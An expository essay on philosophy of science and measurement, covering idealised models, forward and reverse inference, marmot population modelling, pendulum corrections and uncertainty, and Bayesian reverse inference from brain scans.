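# How idealised models relate to the real systems they describe: from laboratory measurements to claims about the world

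## The objects and inferences involved in studying the world through a model

An idealised model is a simplified representation of part of the world that relies on some assumptions its users know to be false. Physicists treat planets as points, economists treat buyers as perfectly informed, and ecologists treat a few hundred animals scattered over several mountains as one evenly mixed population. They do this because the real systems are too complicated to study whole. They work out a result in the model, then claim that it also holds, at least roughly, for the real system.

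Several separate inferences lie between a measurement and a claim about the world. A scientist reads an instrument and corrects the reading. She then works out which state in the model would have produced the corrected figure, derives what else follows from that state, and infers that the result holds in the world. The same steps apply when an engineer tows a small hull through a tank to learn about a ship, a pharmacologist doses mice to learn about patients, or a company gives an AI system a batch of test questions to learn how it will treat customers. A mistake at any step can make the final claim wrong, and the wrong claim alone doesn't show which step was at fault, so the objects and inferences involved need separate names. These names come from literatures that developed largely apart, including metrology, the philosophy of physics and the sociology of science, and no single author uses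 all of them.

### The things studied and the things imagined

The *target system* is the part of the world that the final claim is about. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann's *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term for the selected part or aspect of the world that a model represents. A pond contains fish, bacteria, dissolved nitrogen and much else. Before any model can apply to it, an ecologist has to select the target by deciding where the system ends, how to divide it into parts, and which parts to ignore.

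The *research object* is the concrete thing that the scientist handles or watches. Sometimes it is part of the target, but often it is not. An ethnographer may spend years in one Boston neighbourhood and then publish an argument about cities. A biologist may keep a particular vial of fruit flies to learn how flies move towards light, use that to learn how they see, and use that in turn to learn what certain genes do in the degeneration of nerve cells. Sociologists of science draw a distinction, with roots in Aristotle, between the material research object, which leaves traces that instruments can record, and the epistemic target, which is what the researchers want to understand. An epistemic target is a looser notion than a target system. It is an object as some discipline conceives it, such as "globalisation", and a researcher can have one without believing that any single thing in the world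 corresponds to it. When the research object is something other than the target, as when researchers study mice to learn about patients, it serves as a *stand-in*.

Rheinberger (2004), in *Experimental Systems*, complicates this division. He calls the object of an experiment an epistemic thing. It is material enough to manipulate, but "blurred by definition" because it embodies what the experimenters do not yet know. The instruments and devices around it, which he calls technical objects, have settled properties. An epistemic thing can become a technical object, and the reverse can also happen. For example, biochemists first studied the DNA-copying enzyme of a hot-spring bacterium for its own sake, and laboratories now buy it as a reagent. Experimenters who cannot yet say exactly what their object is also cannot say exactly what they are measuring.

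A *reading* is what an instrument or test shows before anyone corrects or interprets it. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the official vocabulary of measurement, calls this an "indication" and notes that it need not be the same kind of quantity as the one of interest. A platinum thermometer, for example, gives an electrical resistance, while the experimenter wants a temperature. The *measured value* is the quantity that the scientist assigns to the research object after correction and calibration, together with its uncertainty. JCGM accepts the short term "measured value" only where no ambiguity can arise, because some people use it for the indication. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frigg and Hartmann similarly distinguish raw data from a "model of data", the cleaned and often smoothed version, and note that scientists test theories against the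 cleaned version.

Two more terms, *model object* and *theoretical model*, refer to things that exist only in thought and on paper. The Argentine-Canadian physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge distinguished these two senses of "model" in *Concepts of Model* (1973), where he complained of the "merry confusion" surrounding the word. A model object, or schema, is a simplified idea of a thing. A theoretical model, or specific theory, is a set of statements, usually equations, about how the model object behaves. Machado (2024), in *Making Sense of Models and Modelling in Science Education*, illustrates the model object with the Moon, which an astronomer may represent as a point mass, a sphere or a slightly flattened spheroid. These representations don't predict anything until the astronomer adds a general theory, such as classical mechanics. The point mass and classical mechanics together make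 a theoretical model, which predicts an orbit that the astronomer can check against observations.

Physicists can change the model object and the general theory independently. They can combine the ideal gas with either classical or relativistic mechanics, which gives two different theoretical models. They can also keep the mechanics and replace the ideal gas with Van der Waals's gas, whose molecules take up room and attract one another. So when a theoretical model fails a test, the fault may lie in the model object rather than the general theory. As Machado explains, Bunge also allowed for theoretical models with no general theory. Galileo, for example, related distances to times while suspending judgement on why the relation held. Bunge called models of this sort black boxes.

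An *idealised model* consists of a model object and its theoretical model, some of whose assumptions the users know are false of the target. For a grandfather clock, the research object is a metal bob on a rod and the model object is a point mass on a weightless string. The theoretical model is the equation T = 2π√(L/g), which gives the period T of a small swing from the length L and the gravitational acceleration g.

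### Idealisation, abstraction and approximation

Philosophers use these three words in conflicting ways. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes *abstraction*, which leaves things out of a description, from *idealisation*, which treats a thing as having features that it clearly lacks. A description of the planets' positions over time that leaves out their colour and chemistry is an abstraction, and it may still be true. Geneticists idealise when they assume that a population is infinitely large, which they know is false. Levy (2018), in *Idealization and abstraction*, refines this distinction and credits it to Martin Jones as well as to Godfrey-Smith.

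The distinction between omitting a feature and misdescribing it is hard to maintain in mathematics. A prose description can leave friction out, but an equation of motion without a friction term describes a body on which friction is zero, even if the accompanying text describes friction as merely "omitted". Godfrey-Smith counts this among the sources of the confusion between the two. Philosophers also disagree about whether an abstraction can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki allow that it can, for instance when it neglects a cause that matters.

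An *approximation* is an inexact description of the target. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) gives the example of a body falling from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed after t seconds is v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where k is a friction coefficient. For small k and early times, this is very nearly v = gt. With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and k = 0.1 per second, the full formula gives 9.3 metres per second after one second and the short formula gives 9.8, about 5 per cent too much. After ten seconds they give 62 and 98, and few people would call the short formula a good approximation at that point.

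Norton uses "idealisation" only for a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly, and not for an inexact description alone. Here the second system would be the same body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly right. His usage and Godfrey-Smith's usually pick out the same cases, since describing a real body falsely as free of friction also describes an imaginary frictionless body truly. They differ where no suitable second system exists. For example, a colony of bacteria grows almost exponentially, n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), although the formula yields fractions of a bacterium. The fractional error shrinks as the colony gets larger, but imagining an infinite colony does not remove it, because the formula would then read "infinity = infinity". The exponential law is therefore a good approximation with no corresponding idealised system.

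The broader sense of idealisation, as an assumption known to be false, is enough for asking how far a model's assumptions affect its conclusions. Scientists can often test whether a conclusion depends on a particular false assumption by relaxing the assumption and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Philosophers call this de-idealisation.

### Forward and reverse inference

*Forward inference* predicts a reading from an assumed state. For example, the pendulum equation gives a period of 2.01 seconds for a pendulum one metre long, with g = 9.81 m/s². *Reverse inference* works out the state from a reading. Mathematicians call these the forward problem and the inverse problem. According to MathWorld, the inverse problem is difficult partly because different values of the unknown quantities may be consistent with the same data.

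A pendulum's period determines only the ratio of its length to g, so somebody has to measure the length separately to calculate g from the period. A stopwatch time of 2.01 seconds fits a one-metre pendulum on Earth and a 16.5-centimetre pendulum on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², equally well.

Mosegaard and Tarantola (2000), in *Probabilistic Approach to Inverse Problems*, list the elements of any such problem: uncertain data, possibly vague prior information about the unknown quantities, and a physical theory that relates those quantities to the data. Forward inference needs only the theory and an assumed state. Reverse inference also needs a reason to prefer one of the states that fit the data. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, in *Inverse Problems*, attribute the difficulty to a lack of information. An infinite set of candidate solutions may explain the measurements, so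 the analyst has to add information to choose among them. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine this added information with the data.

Different states can predict the same reading, and uncertainty in the measured value also makes it hard to tell apart states that predict slightly different readings. Checking that a favoured explanation predicts the reading is a forward inference, and every rival explanation that predicts the same reading passes the same check. A scientist can easily overlook this and consider the matter settled once the favoured explanation passes.

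### From marmot counts to a claim about habitat

The Vancouver Island marmot is a large, sociable ground squirrel and critically endangered. Its numbers fell by 80 to 90 per cent from the 1980s and reached a low of about 70 in 1998, although nobody hunted it, its food supply had not changed, and no new predator or competitor had arrived. The ecologist Justin Brashares and his colleagues approached the puzzle with one of the simplest models in ecology, logistic growth:

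dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

In the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), N is the number of marmots, r is the population's growth rate when it has ample room, and K is the carrying capacity. While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows almost exponentially. As N approaches K, growth slows towards zero. An ecologist who fits the resulting curve to a series of field counts gets an estimate of K and, with it, a claim about how many marmots the habitat can support.

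The first decisions concern the target. Brashares and his colleagues had to establish where the marmots lived by estimating their territories from long observation. They took individual animals, rather than genes or whole ecosystems, as their units. They also chose to leave out predators, because predation had risen only slightly in the mid-1990s and because prey usually breed faster when predators take more of them, whereas these marmots were breeding less. A wrong omission at this stage can go unnoticed for years. Plant ecologists long left below-ground processes out of their models of drought, and got erratic predictions until they included them.

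The research object was the subset of marmots that observers could follow, which may differ from the rest. The team watched them for three years. Before comparing its records with others going back to 1973, it checked that the populations had not moved, because a change of location could have been mistaken for a change in the animals.

The readings are counts of the marmots that observers see, so measuring N requires a correction for those they miss, such as marmots in their burrows. Suppose observers see 80 per cent of the marmots every year and nobody corrects for this. The counts then follow a logistic curve with the same r and with K at 80 per cent of its true value. The curve fits as well as it would fit complete counts, but the resulting claim about how many marmots the habitat can support is a fifth too low.

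In the logistic equation, the model object is a population described only by its size, without ages, sexes or social life, in a habitat where K never changes. Ecologists bring age and sex back in when they estimate r, which they calculate from a table of births, deaths and fecundity at each age. That table provides the kind of extra information that reverse inference needs, but patchy observations of births and deaths will distort it. Social life was still left out, although it turned out to matter for this species.

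The team ran into trouble when it compared the equation with the falling population. With r positive, logistic growth yields a decline only if N is greater than K. A mechanical fit would therefore put the carrying capacity below 70, even though the habitat had recently held at least 350 marmots and had lost none of its food. Brashares and his colleagues concluded instead that the population showed an Allee effect, in which growth slows or turns negative at low density because there are so few animals. Marmots in sparse colonies have fewer others to help guard and care for the young, spend more time foraging and looking for mates, and breed less.

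A common way to write an Allee effect into the equation is to add a factor with a threshold, A:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

Below A, the population shrinks even when there is food to spare. Counts alone may not distinguish this kind of decline from overcrowding. In an invented example with r = 0.2 per year and N = 70, plain logistic growth with K = 57 gives a loss of about 3 marmots a year, and so does the Allee version with K = 300 and A = 100. The same observed decline therefore fits both an overfull habitat and one that is more than three-quarters empty. In the real case, other observations decided between the two explanations. Food was plentiful, and the marmots of the 2000s divided their time between foraging and socialising differently from those of the 1970s.

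The last step is to translate K, a constant in an equation, into a statement about a mountainside. This requires a rule for the translation, and philosophers disagree about what makes a model represent its target. Even a well-estimated K describes the conditions under which the ecologists counted, and a new predator or a run of bad winters could change how many marmots the same meadows support. The choice of K also has consequences for policy. If 60 captive-bred marmots were released, bringing N to 130, the population would shrink at a rate of 33 a year under the plain equation with K = 57, but grow by about 4 a year under the Allee version. The recovery programme on Vancouver Island has relied mainly on captive breeding rather than the more usual culling of predators.

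## From instrument readings to a measured value

An ecologist has to correct a count of marmots for the animals that observers miss, and most other readings need corrections too. Measuring gravity with a pendulum shows the whole process on a small scale. No dial on the apparatus shows g, the acceleration due to gravity. The experimenter reads a length L and a period T and calculates g by turning the pendulum equation round:

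g = 4π²L/T²

The ideal pendulum equation gives a period of 2.0061 seconds for L = 1.000 m and g = 9.81 m/s². Its derivation requires a massless string, a heavy bob of infinitesimal size, a rigid support, very small swings and no damping (Lyons, 2017, *Practical Statistics*). Nobody can build such a pendulum, and the equation is exact only for that case. Lenzen and Multhauf (1966), in *Development of Gravity Pendulums in the 19th Century*, put the word "simple" in quotation marks whenever they mean a real ball on a real wire.

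Suppose a student hangs a brass ball of radius 2.5 cm from a light thread, with its centre 1.000 m below the pivot, in a place where the true value of g is 9.81 m/s². She lets it swing about 10 degrees to either side and uses a stopwatch to time a hundred complete swings, there and back.

### Recording the readings and deciding which to keep

Timing a hundred swings together spreads the error of starting and stopping the watch over all of them. According to *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, this works well for small swings but badly for large ones, because the period shortens considerably as air friction reduces the swing.

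The student's six timings (invented here) are 200.95, 201.17, 201.02, 201.11, 201.03 and 199.05 seconds. The last is shorter than the average of the others by almost exactly one period, so she probably counted 99 swings as 100, which is a good reason to discard it. Without it, the mean is 201.06 seconds and the ideal formula gives g = 9.766. Including it gives 9.799, which is closer to the truth only because the miscount shortens the average time and partly cancels the lengthening caused by the wide swing. If she had chosen the timings that brought her closest to the textbook value, she would have kept the miscounted one.

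A sixth timing of 201.45 seconds would be harder to deal with, since no obvious slip explains it. Suppose her rule is to discard anything more than two standard deviations from the mean. If she calculates the mean and standard deviation from all six timings, the sixth lies 1.8 standard deviations from the mean and she keeps it, but if she calculates them from the other five, it lies 4.6 away and she discards it. Her choice changes g by 0.006. The timings alone don't determine which rule to use, but she can choose one before she sees them or report the result both ways.

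By this stage the student has replaced her raw readings with a cleaned version, the mean of five timings. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued in 1962 that a hierarchy of models runs from general theory down to such *models of data*. Giere, in *Models of Experiments* (2018), adds a model of the experiment at the bottom of the hierarchy, because nobody can understand a set of data without knowing what produced it. His example is a gamma-ray telescope on a satellite. Its raw data are records of individual gamma rays, but astronomers usually work from a model of those data, a smooth coloured map that software builds from the records.

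Even published tables of "measurements" can consist of such models. *Indications of a Fifth Force Coupling to Baryon Number* (2021) reanalyses the results of H. H. Potter's pendulum test of whether different substances fall equally fast. The periods in Potter's table already include corrections for buoyancy, the size of the swing and the position of the centre of mass. He also corrected for changes in the pendulum's length, based on how far his micrometer readings departed from an expected straight line, so anyone who reuses the table also relies on that line.

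*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) draws a related distinction between data and phenomena. *Data* are the records that a particular apparatus produces on a particular occasion, and they reflect the quirks of that apparatus. *Phenomena* are stable features of the world that scientists infer from data and that theories explain. In one example, the data are scattered thermometer readings and the phenomenon is the melting point of lead. For the student, the phenomenon is the strength of gravity at her bench. No theory of gravity explains, or needs to explain, why her watch showed 201.17 on the second run.

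### Correcting for known influences

The width of the swing matters most here. Field and Hazlett, in *Kater's Pendulum*, show that, to a first correction, the period is longer than the ideal one by a fraction θ²/16, where θ is the amplitude in radians. At an amplitude of ten degrees (0.1745 radians), the period is 0.19 per cent longer, and the ideal formula gives g as 9.773 m/s² instead of 9.81 m/s². That is a large error by the standards of the subject. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer found that a clock adjusted in Paris lost 2 minutes and 28 seconds a day at Cayenne, near the equator, because gravity is weaker there. That loss is 0.17 per cent, slightly less than the effect of a ten-degree swing.

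Because the pendulum's bob is a ball of radius r, it is slightly harder to turn about the pivot than a point of the same mass at its centre. This multiplies the square of the period, T², by 1 + 2r²/(5L²), where L is the distance from the pivot to the centre of the ball.

Air acts on the bob in two ways. Its buoyancy offsets a little of the bob's weight, and the moving bob pushes some air along with it. Eighteenth-century observers allowed for the buoyancy. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel added the second effect in the 1820s, unaware that Du Buat had discovered it in 1786. Millersville University's *Experiment of The Month* gives a calculation for a brass bob in water, in which the fluid adds inertia equal to half the mass of the fluid displaced. For a brass bob (8,400 kg/m³) in air (1.2 kg/m³), the two effects together raise T² by 0.021 per cent. In water, the same formula gives a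 period about 10 per cent longer.

The support can sway too. In 1875 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who measured gravity for the US Coast Survey, studied the stand of his own instrument. He calculated that its swaying required correcting the length of the seconds pendulum by over 0.2 mm, or about 0.02 per cent. This ideal pendulum takes one second to swing each way and is about 994 mm long. A light ball on a solid bracket would disturb its support much less, but the table below uses Peirce's fraction.

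| Influence | Lengthens the period by | Lowers the calculated g by |
|---|---|---|
| Swing of 10 degrees | 0.190% | 0.037 m/s² |
| Ball of radius 2.5 cm | 0.013% | 0.0025 m/s² |
| Buoyancy and inertia of the air | 0.011% | 0.0021 m/s² |
| Swaying stand | 0.010% | 0.0020 m/s² |

All four errors have the same sign, so they add up, and together they account for the gap between 9.766 and 9.81.

Each correction comes from another model, which can itself be wrong. Isaac Newton tested his third law of motion by letting pendulums collide, and had to correct for the speed they lost to air resistance. *The Mathematics and Physics of Diderot. I. On Pendulums and Air Resistance* (Dahmen, 2014) recounts that his correction amounted to a resistance proportional to speed. Denis Diderot objected in 1748 that the resistance should grow with the square of the speed. Newton had considered both laws elsewhere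 in the *Principia*, and had fitted a combination of powers of the speed to his own experiments.

An experimenter can sometimes redesign the apparatus so that a correction is no longer needed. In 1817 Henry Kater built a pendulum that could swing from either of two knife edges, one near each end. He adjusted weights along the rod until the period was the same from both. The distance between the knife edges then equalled the length of the ideal pendulum with that period, so he did not need to know how the mass was distributed. Bessel showed that a suitably symmetrical version would also cancel the effects of the air, though neither design corrected for the swaying of the stand.

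### Calibration and the measurement equation

The student has so far trusted her watch and her ruler. If the watch gains ten seconds a day, her measured period is 0.012 per cent too long and her value of g is 0.0023 m/s² too low, however often she repeats the timing. *Calibration* compares an instrument with a reference and records how its indications relate to the reference values, so that such errors can be corrected. Giordani and Mari (2026), in *Measurement and simulation*, give the example of an alcohol thermometer, whose column length means nothing to anyone else until calibration links lengths to temperatures.

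A calibration also holds only under particular conditions. A metal ruler expands in the heat, and Pierre Bouguer allowed for changes in his measuring rod when he swung pendulums in the Andes in 1737. Newton used the same effect to explain why the pendulum length Richer measured at Cayenne differed from the length Newton had predicted. The ruler could have expanded, but a correction made to rescue a prediction needs a separate check, such as measuring the ruler at both temperatures.

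Giordani and Mari also separate the *measurand*, the quantity someone intends to measure, from the *effective property*, the quantity that acts on the instrument. A surveyor may want the value of g at sea level when her pendulum is on a mountain. By the inverse-square law alone, gravity at 1,000 metres is about 0.003 m/s² weaker than at sea level. Bouguer worked out a further correction for the pull of the rock underneath, which acts in the opposite direction. Lyons points out that the correction depends on the local geology, and that two theories may give different factors.

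Putting the corrections together gives an equation for the period:

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16) × √(1 + c)

Here c is the combined effect of the ball, the air and the stand on T², about 0.00066. This forward model predicts the period from g. Sommer, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling of Networked Measuring Systems*, explain that metrologists, the specialists in measurement, invert such a model to obtain a backward one, the *measurement equation*:

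g = (4π²L/T²) × (1 + θ²/16)² × (1 + c)

Inverting the forward model takes one line of algebra here and, with the student's mean period of 2.0106 seconds, gives 9.810. Sommer and colleagues warn that, in general, the inversion may be numerically unstable, so that small errors in the reading can produce large errors in the answer.

### Stating the uncertainty

The five good timings have a standard deviation of 0.085 seconds. Dividing by √5 gives an uncertainty of 0.038 seconds for their mean, or 0.019 per cent. Suppose the student can measure the length to within 1 mm, which is 0.1 per cent. For products and quotients, Lyons gives a rule that applies when the errors are small and independent:

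(σ_g/g)² = (σ_L/L)² + (2σ_T/T)²

Each σ is the uncertainty of the quantity in its subscript. The factor of 2 is there because g depends on the square of the period. The result is 0.107 per cent, or 0.010 m/s².

If she attached this uncertainty to the uncorrected value, she would report 9.766 ± 0.010, and the true value would differ from hers by more than four times the stated uncertainty. The uncertainty is calculated correctly, but it covers only the errors in her timing and length measurements. The wide swing causes a *systematic* error, which shifts every run in the same direction and so doesn't show up in the scatter.

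Correcting for the swing removes most of the error but adds some uncertainty. If she knows the amplitude only to within a degree, the correction to g is uncertain by 0.076 per cent, and her final result is 9.810 ± 0.013. Reducing the swing to 3 degrees would cut that uncertainty to 0.023 per cent. She can't reduce the swing indefinitely, because an electronic detector may become noisy when the pendulum passes it very slowly, as Field and Hazlett warn.

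The number of corrections worth making depends on the precision she needs. The ball, the air and the stand together shift g by 0.0065, which is less than her uncertainty, so with this apparatus she could reasonably ignore them. If she measured the length to 0.1 mm and timed a hundred small swings to 0.01 seconds, her uncertainty would fall to about 0.0014, and the shift would be too large to ignore. Nelson and Olsson, in *Pendulum* (1986), obtained g to four significant figures from a simple laboratory experiment by working through the corrections. *A Simple Pendulum Determination of the Gravitational Constant* (2010) describes a far more precise apparatus. Its builders made three corrections to the simple pendulum model but ignored the size of the swing and the damping, because each changed the result by less than about one part in a million.

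The same measured value can support different conclusions depending on its uncertainty. Lyons imagines a test of general relativity in which the measured value divided by the predicted value is 0.970. If the uncertainty is 0.05, the result agrees with the theory. If it is 0.006, the result conflicts with the theory. If it is 0.7, the result is too imprecise to test the theory, and a better experiment is needed.

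Comparing g at two places is easier than measuring it at either one. An experimenter who carries the same pendulum from one to the other needs only the two periods, because g₂/g₁ = T₁²/T₂². The length cancels, as does any error that affects both measurements by the same fraction. Bouguer used this method. It fails if the pendulum's length changes on the journey, and nineteenth-century surveyors argued about how to detect such changes.

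### Whether the model counts as an instrument

The same 201.06 seconds gives g = 9.766 with one model of the pendulum and 9.810 with another. Cases like this support the model-based account of measurement developed by Eran Tal and others. In one version, which Giordani and Mari summarise, measuring a quantity means inferring the value of a parameter in an idealised model from the final state of a physical process. The student needs such a model to get a value for g from the measured time and length.

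Giordani and Mari accept that theory surrounds the physical part of a measurement, but they think some accounts of measurement leave out something important. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that measuring locates an object in a space of possible values. Giordani and Mari reply that locating an object in this way is different from giving information about a defined measurand, the quantity through which the object acts on the instrument.

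Margaret Morrison used the pendulum to argue that models can themselves function as measuring instruments. Boge, in *Models* (2025), reconstructs her argument in two steps. First, nobody can get a realistic value of g, the acceleration due to gravity, without models that correct for the idealisations. Second, whatever is indispensable for getting a realistic value functions as a measuring instrument. Boge accepts the first step but rejects the second, because measuring involves both physical actions and inferences, and a model can be indispensable to the inferences without being a measuring instrument.

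Boge thinks changes in the measured system must cause the changes in an instrument's reading. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who knows in advance what a system will do and adjusts a dial to match. The dial is always right, but it is a poor measuring device because the system has no effect on it. The pendulum meets Boge's requirement because it would slow down if gravity weakened, but the measurement equation would give the same g until somebody entered a new period.

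Wendy Parker defends a more limited claim, that a computer simulation's output can be a measurement outcome when it is used to correct an instrument reading. For example, a cold thermometer cools a very small cup of tea, so its reading needs a correction, which a simulation might supply. Boge replies that the output is either an inference about the tea or a reading of the computer's own state. Physicists do tune simulations to data much as they calibrate instruments, also to reduce error. But getting finer resolution from a particle detector requires building smaller cells, whereas correcting a faulty simulation of the detector requires only changing its assumptions.

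Boge's objection to the second step seems right, but it doesn't apply to another reading of Morrison. She wrote that measuring with a pendulum requires a sophisticated model of the apparatus "that renders it a measuring instrument". Boge notices that "it" could mean the apparatus, but takes the word to mean the model because of Morrison's wider aims. If "it" means the apparatus, then a ball on a thread becomes an instrument for measuring g only when somebody has a model that connects its period to gravity. The student's two values for g are good evidence for that weaker claim.

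### Signs that a measured value is wrong

A measured value can depend partly on the experimenter's rule for excluding readings. In the student's case, dropping the timing of 201.45 seconds changes g by 0.006, which is more than the uncertainty of 0.004 from the scatter of the other five timings. A reader who saw only one of the two results, with its small uncertainty, could not tell that it depended on the exclusion rule.

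Another warning sign is a result that changes with something that shouldn't affect it. Gravity doesn't depend on how far the student pulls the bob aside, but if she ignores the amplitude correction, she will find g close to 9.80 with a 5-degree swing, 9.77 with 10 degrees and 9.66 with 20. Varying the swing exposes this error, which repeated runs at 10 degrees would not reveal, however many she made.

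Averaging can conceal a disagreement between results, because the formula for the combined uncertainty doesn't test whether they agree. The usual method gives more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. Lyons gives the example of a detector that counts 100 ± 10 cosmic rays in one week and 1 ± 1 the next. The weighted average is an absurd 2 ± 1, because the low count has a small estimated uncertainty and so receives nearly all the weight. Equal weights would give 50.5 ± 5, but Lyons says that nobody should combine such results at all, because somebody probably switched the detector off.

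A discrepancy between instruments helped reveal that Peirce's pendulum stand swayed. In the 1870s several European surveys used reversible pendulums from the Repsold firm in Hamburg. The Prussian general Johann Jacob Baeyer doubted that the stands were steady, and in 1875 Peirce reported that his own bent as the pendulum swung. A special commission nevertheless concluded that the instrument met every requirement, apart from some small changes. Peirce then made measurements in Berlin, where Bessel had determined gravity with a ball on a wire forty years earlier. The Repsold instrument and Bessel's gave lengths for the seconds pendulum that differed by 0.18 mm, which matched the error Peirce had estimated for the stand.

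The Swiss and Austrian surveys replied that their own stands were stable and that Peirce's results applied only to the stands he had examined. Repeating their measurements could not have settled the matter, because each repetition used the same stand. In 1877 the Swiss astronomer Emile Plantamour reported that he and Adolphe Hirsch, who had defended the Swiss stand the year before, had confirmed the effect by experiment. The surveys eventually gave up their plan to measure absolute gravity at every station.

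## Inferring a hidden state from a measurement

The student could calculate a single value of g from her measurement equation because she had measured every other quantity in it. Psychologists who use brain scanners to study the mind have no such equation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. After many corrections, it produces a map of the regions that were more active during one task than during another. The hidden state is what the person was doing mentally, such as reading, planning or feeling pain. Several mental processes can activate the same region, so the map alone can't determine which one occurred.

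A researcher who reasons back from a brain scan to the process that produced it has to list the candidate processes and estimate how often each one produces a scan like this. She also needs each process's base rate, meaning how probable it was before anyone looked at the scan. From these numbers she can calculate how probable each candidate is now, then look for another measurement that would distinguish the remaining ones. The calculation takes one line, and brain researchers argue mostly about the list, the base rates and what question the calculation should answer.

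### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis, here that a certain process took place, and P(E|H) for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. There are two ways to calculate the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence appears, and they must agree:

P(H|E) × P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H)

Dividing both sides by P(E) gives Bayes' rule:

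P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same equation holds for the opposite hypothesis, not-H. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E):

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The last bracket is the *prior odds*, and the left-hand side is the *posterior odds*. The bracket between them is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With only two hypotheses, it is also the *Bayes factor*. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

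People easily confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, P(E|H), with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, P(H|E). Russell Poldrack gives a weather example in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, 30 per cent of days are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. The probability of clouds given rain is then 1, but the probability of rain given clouds is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

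### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of arguments that ignored this difference. Typically, researchers found a region active during their task, noted that other studies had found it active during some mental process, and concluded that their own task engaged that process. In one study, a region called the dorsal striatum became active when people punished others who had cheated them in an economic game, and the researchers inferred that punishing is rewarding. Another team compared the striatum of mother rats suckling their pups with that of rats on cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. These arguments fail as deductions, because the striatum might be active for some other reason. They would be valid only if the region were active when, and only when, the process took place.

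To test how strong such an argument is, Poldrack examined a familiar example, inferring language use from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a cube 20 mm wide, separating those the database listed as language studies from the rest.

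| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 per cent). The ratio of these rates, called the likelihood ratio, is about 2.3. If a researcher initially thought her task had a 50 per cent chance of engaging language, finding the area active raises her odds from 1:1 to about 2.3:1, a probability of 0.69.

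With a prior of 0.1, the same activity raises the probability only to 0.20. Of 1,000 tasks, 100 would engage language. About 19 of those 100 would activate the area, but so would about 76 of the other 900, so only a fifth of the activations would come from tasks that engage language. Low priors are common, since researchers usually turn to reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process. Using the database's base rate, 869 in 3,222, as the prior gives a posterior of 166/365, or 0.45.

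By a convention that Poldrack traces to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. On that scale, activity in Broca's area is weak evidence of language processing. Inactivity there is even less informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.88, which would lower a prior probability of 0.5 only to 0.47.

The ratio also depends on how large a region the researcher counts as "Broca's area". Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point:

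| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from 0.5 | Posterior from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Researchers often equate Broca's area with a part of the frontal lobe that has about the volume of a cube 28 mm on each side, so many published inferences probably rest on a ratio near the bottom of this range.

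All these figures substitute the database's label for the mental process. A "language study" is one in which researchers were studying language, but people may also talk silently to themselves during a memory task or a calculation. Suppose they did so in a quarter of the other comparisons, and that the area was active as often in those as in the language studies. The activation rate without language would then fall from 8.5 to 4.9 per cent, and the likelihood ratio would rise to 3.9. The quarter is hypothetical, but it shows how far mislabelling can move the result. Poldrack thought the databases' categories were much too coarse, and wanted psychologists to build a detailed catalogue of mental processes before anyone relied on strong reverse inferences.

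Repeating the scan would mainly confirm that the area was active, and would leave the cause as uncertain as before. If some process other than language activated the area in the first scan, it would probably do so again in the second. The two scans are therefore not independent evidence, so their ratios of 2.3 cannot be multiplied to give a combined ratio of about 5.

A different kind of evidence can help more. Poldrack's example is a study in which Greene and colleagues gave people moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. The team inferred from brain activity that personal dilemmas like this one engage emotion. They also found that people took longer to call the act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and that impersonal dilemmas showed the opposite pattern. If the response times had a likelihood ratio of 3 (an invented figure) and were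 independent of the scan, the combined ratio would be 6.8, enough to raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.43. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a later critique of the theory that Greene's team defends, cites Klein's objection that the brain regions in question take part in many different processes, which makes the scans "an extremely weak test" of the theory.

### Restricting the alternatives and comparing likelihoods

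Poldrack's figure of 8.5 per cent averages over every task in the database not listed under language, from finger-tapping to listening to music. An experimenter usually knows that most of those tasks were not involved in a particular experiment. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, therefore proposed calculating the probabilities only for the task being performed. As an invented example, suppose a task can engage either silent speech or visual imagery, and that imagery activates Broca's area 2 per cent of the time. With the same 19.1 per cent for language, the likelihood ratio is 9.6, and a prior of 0.5 for silent speech rises to 0.91.

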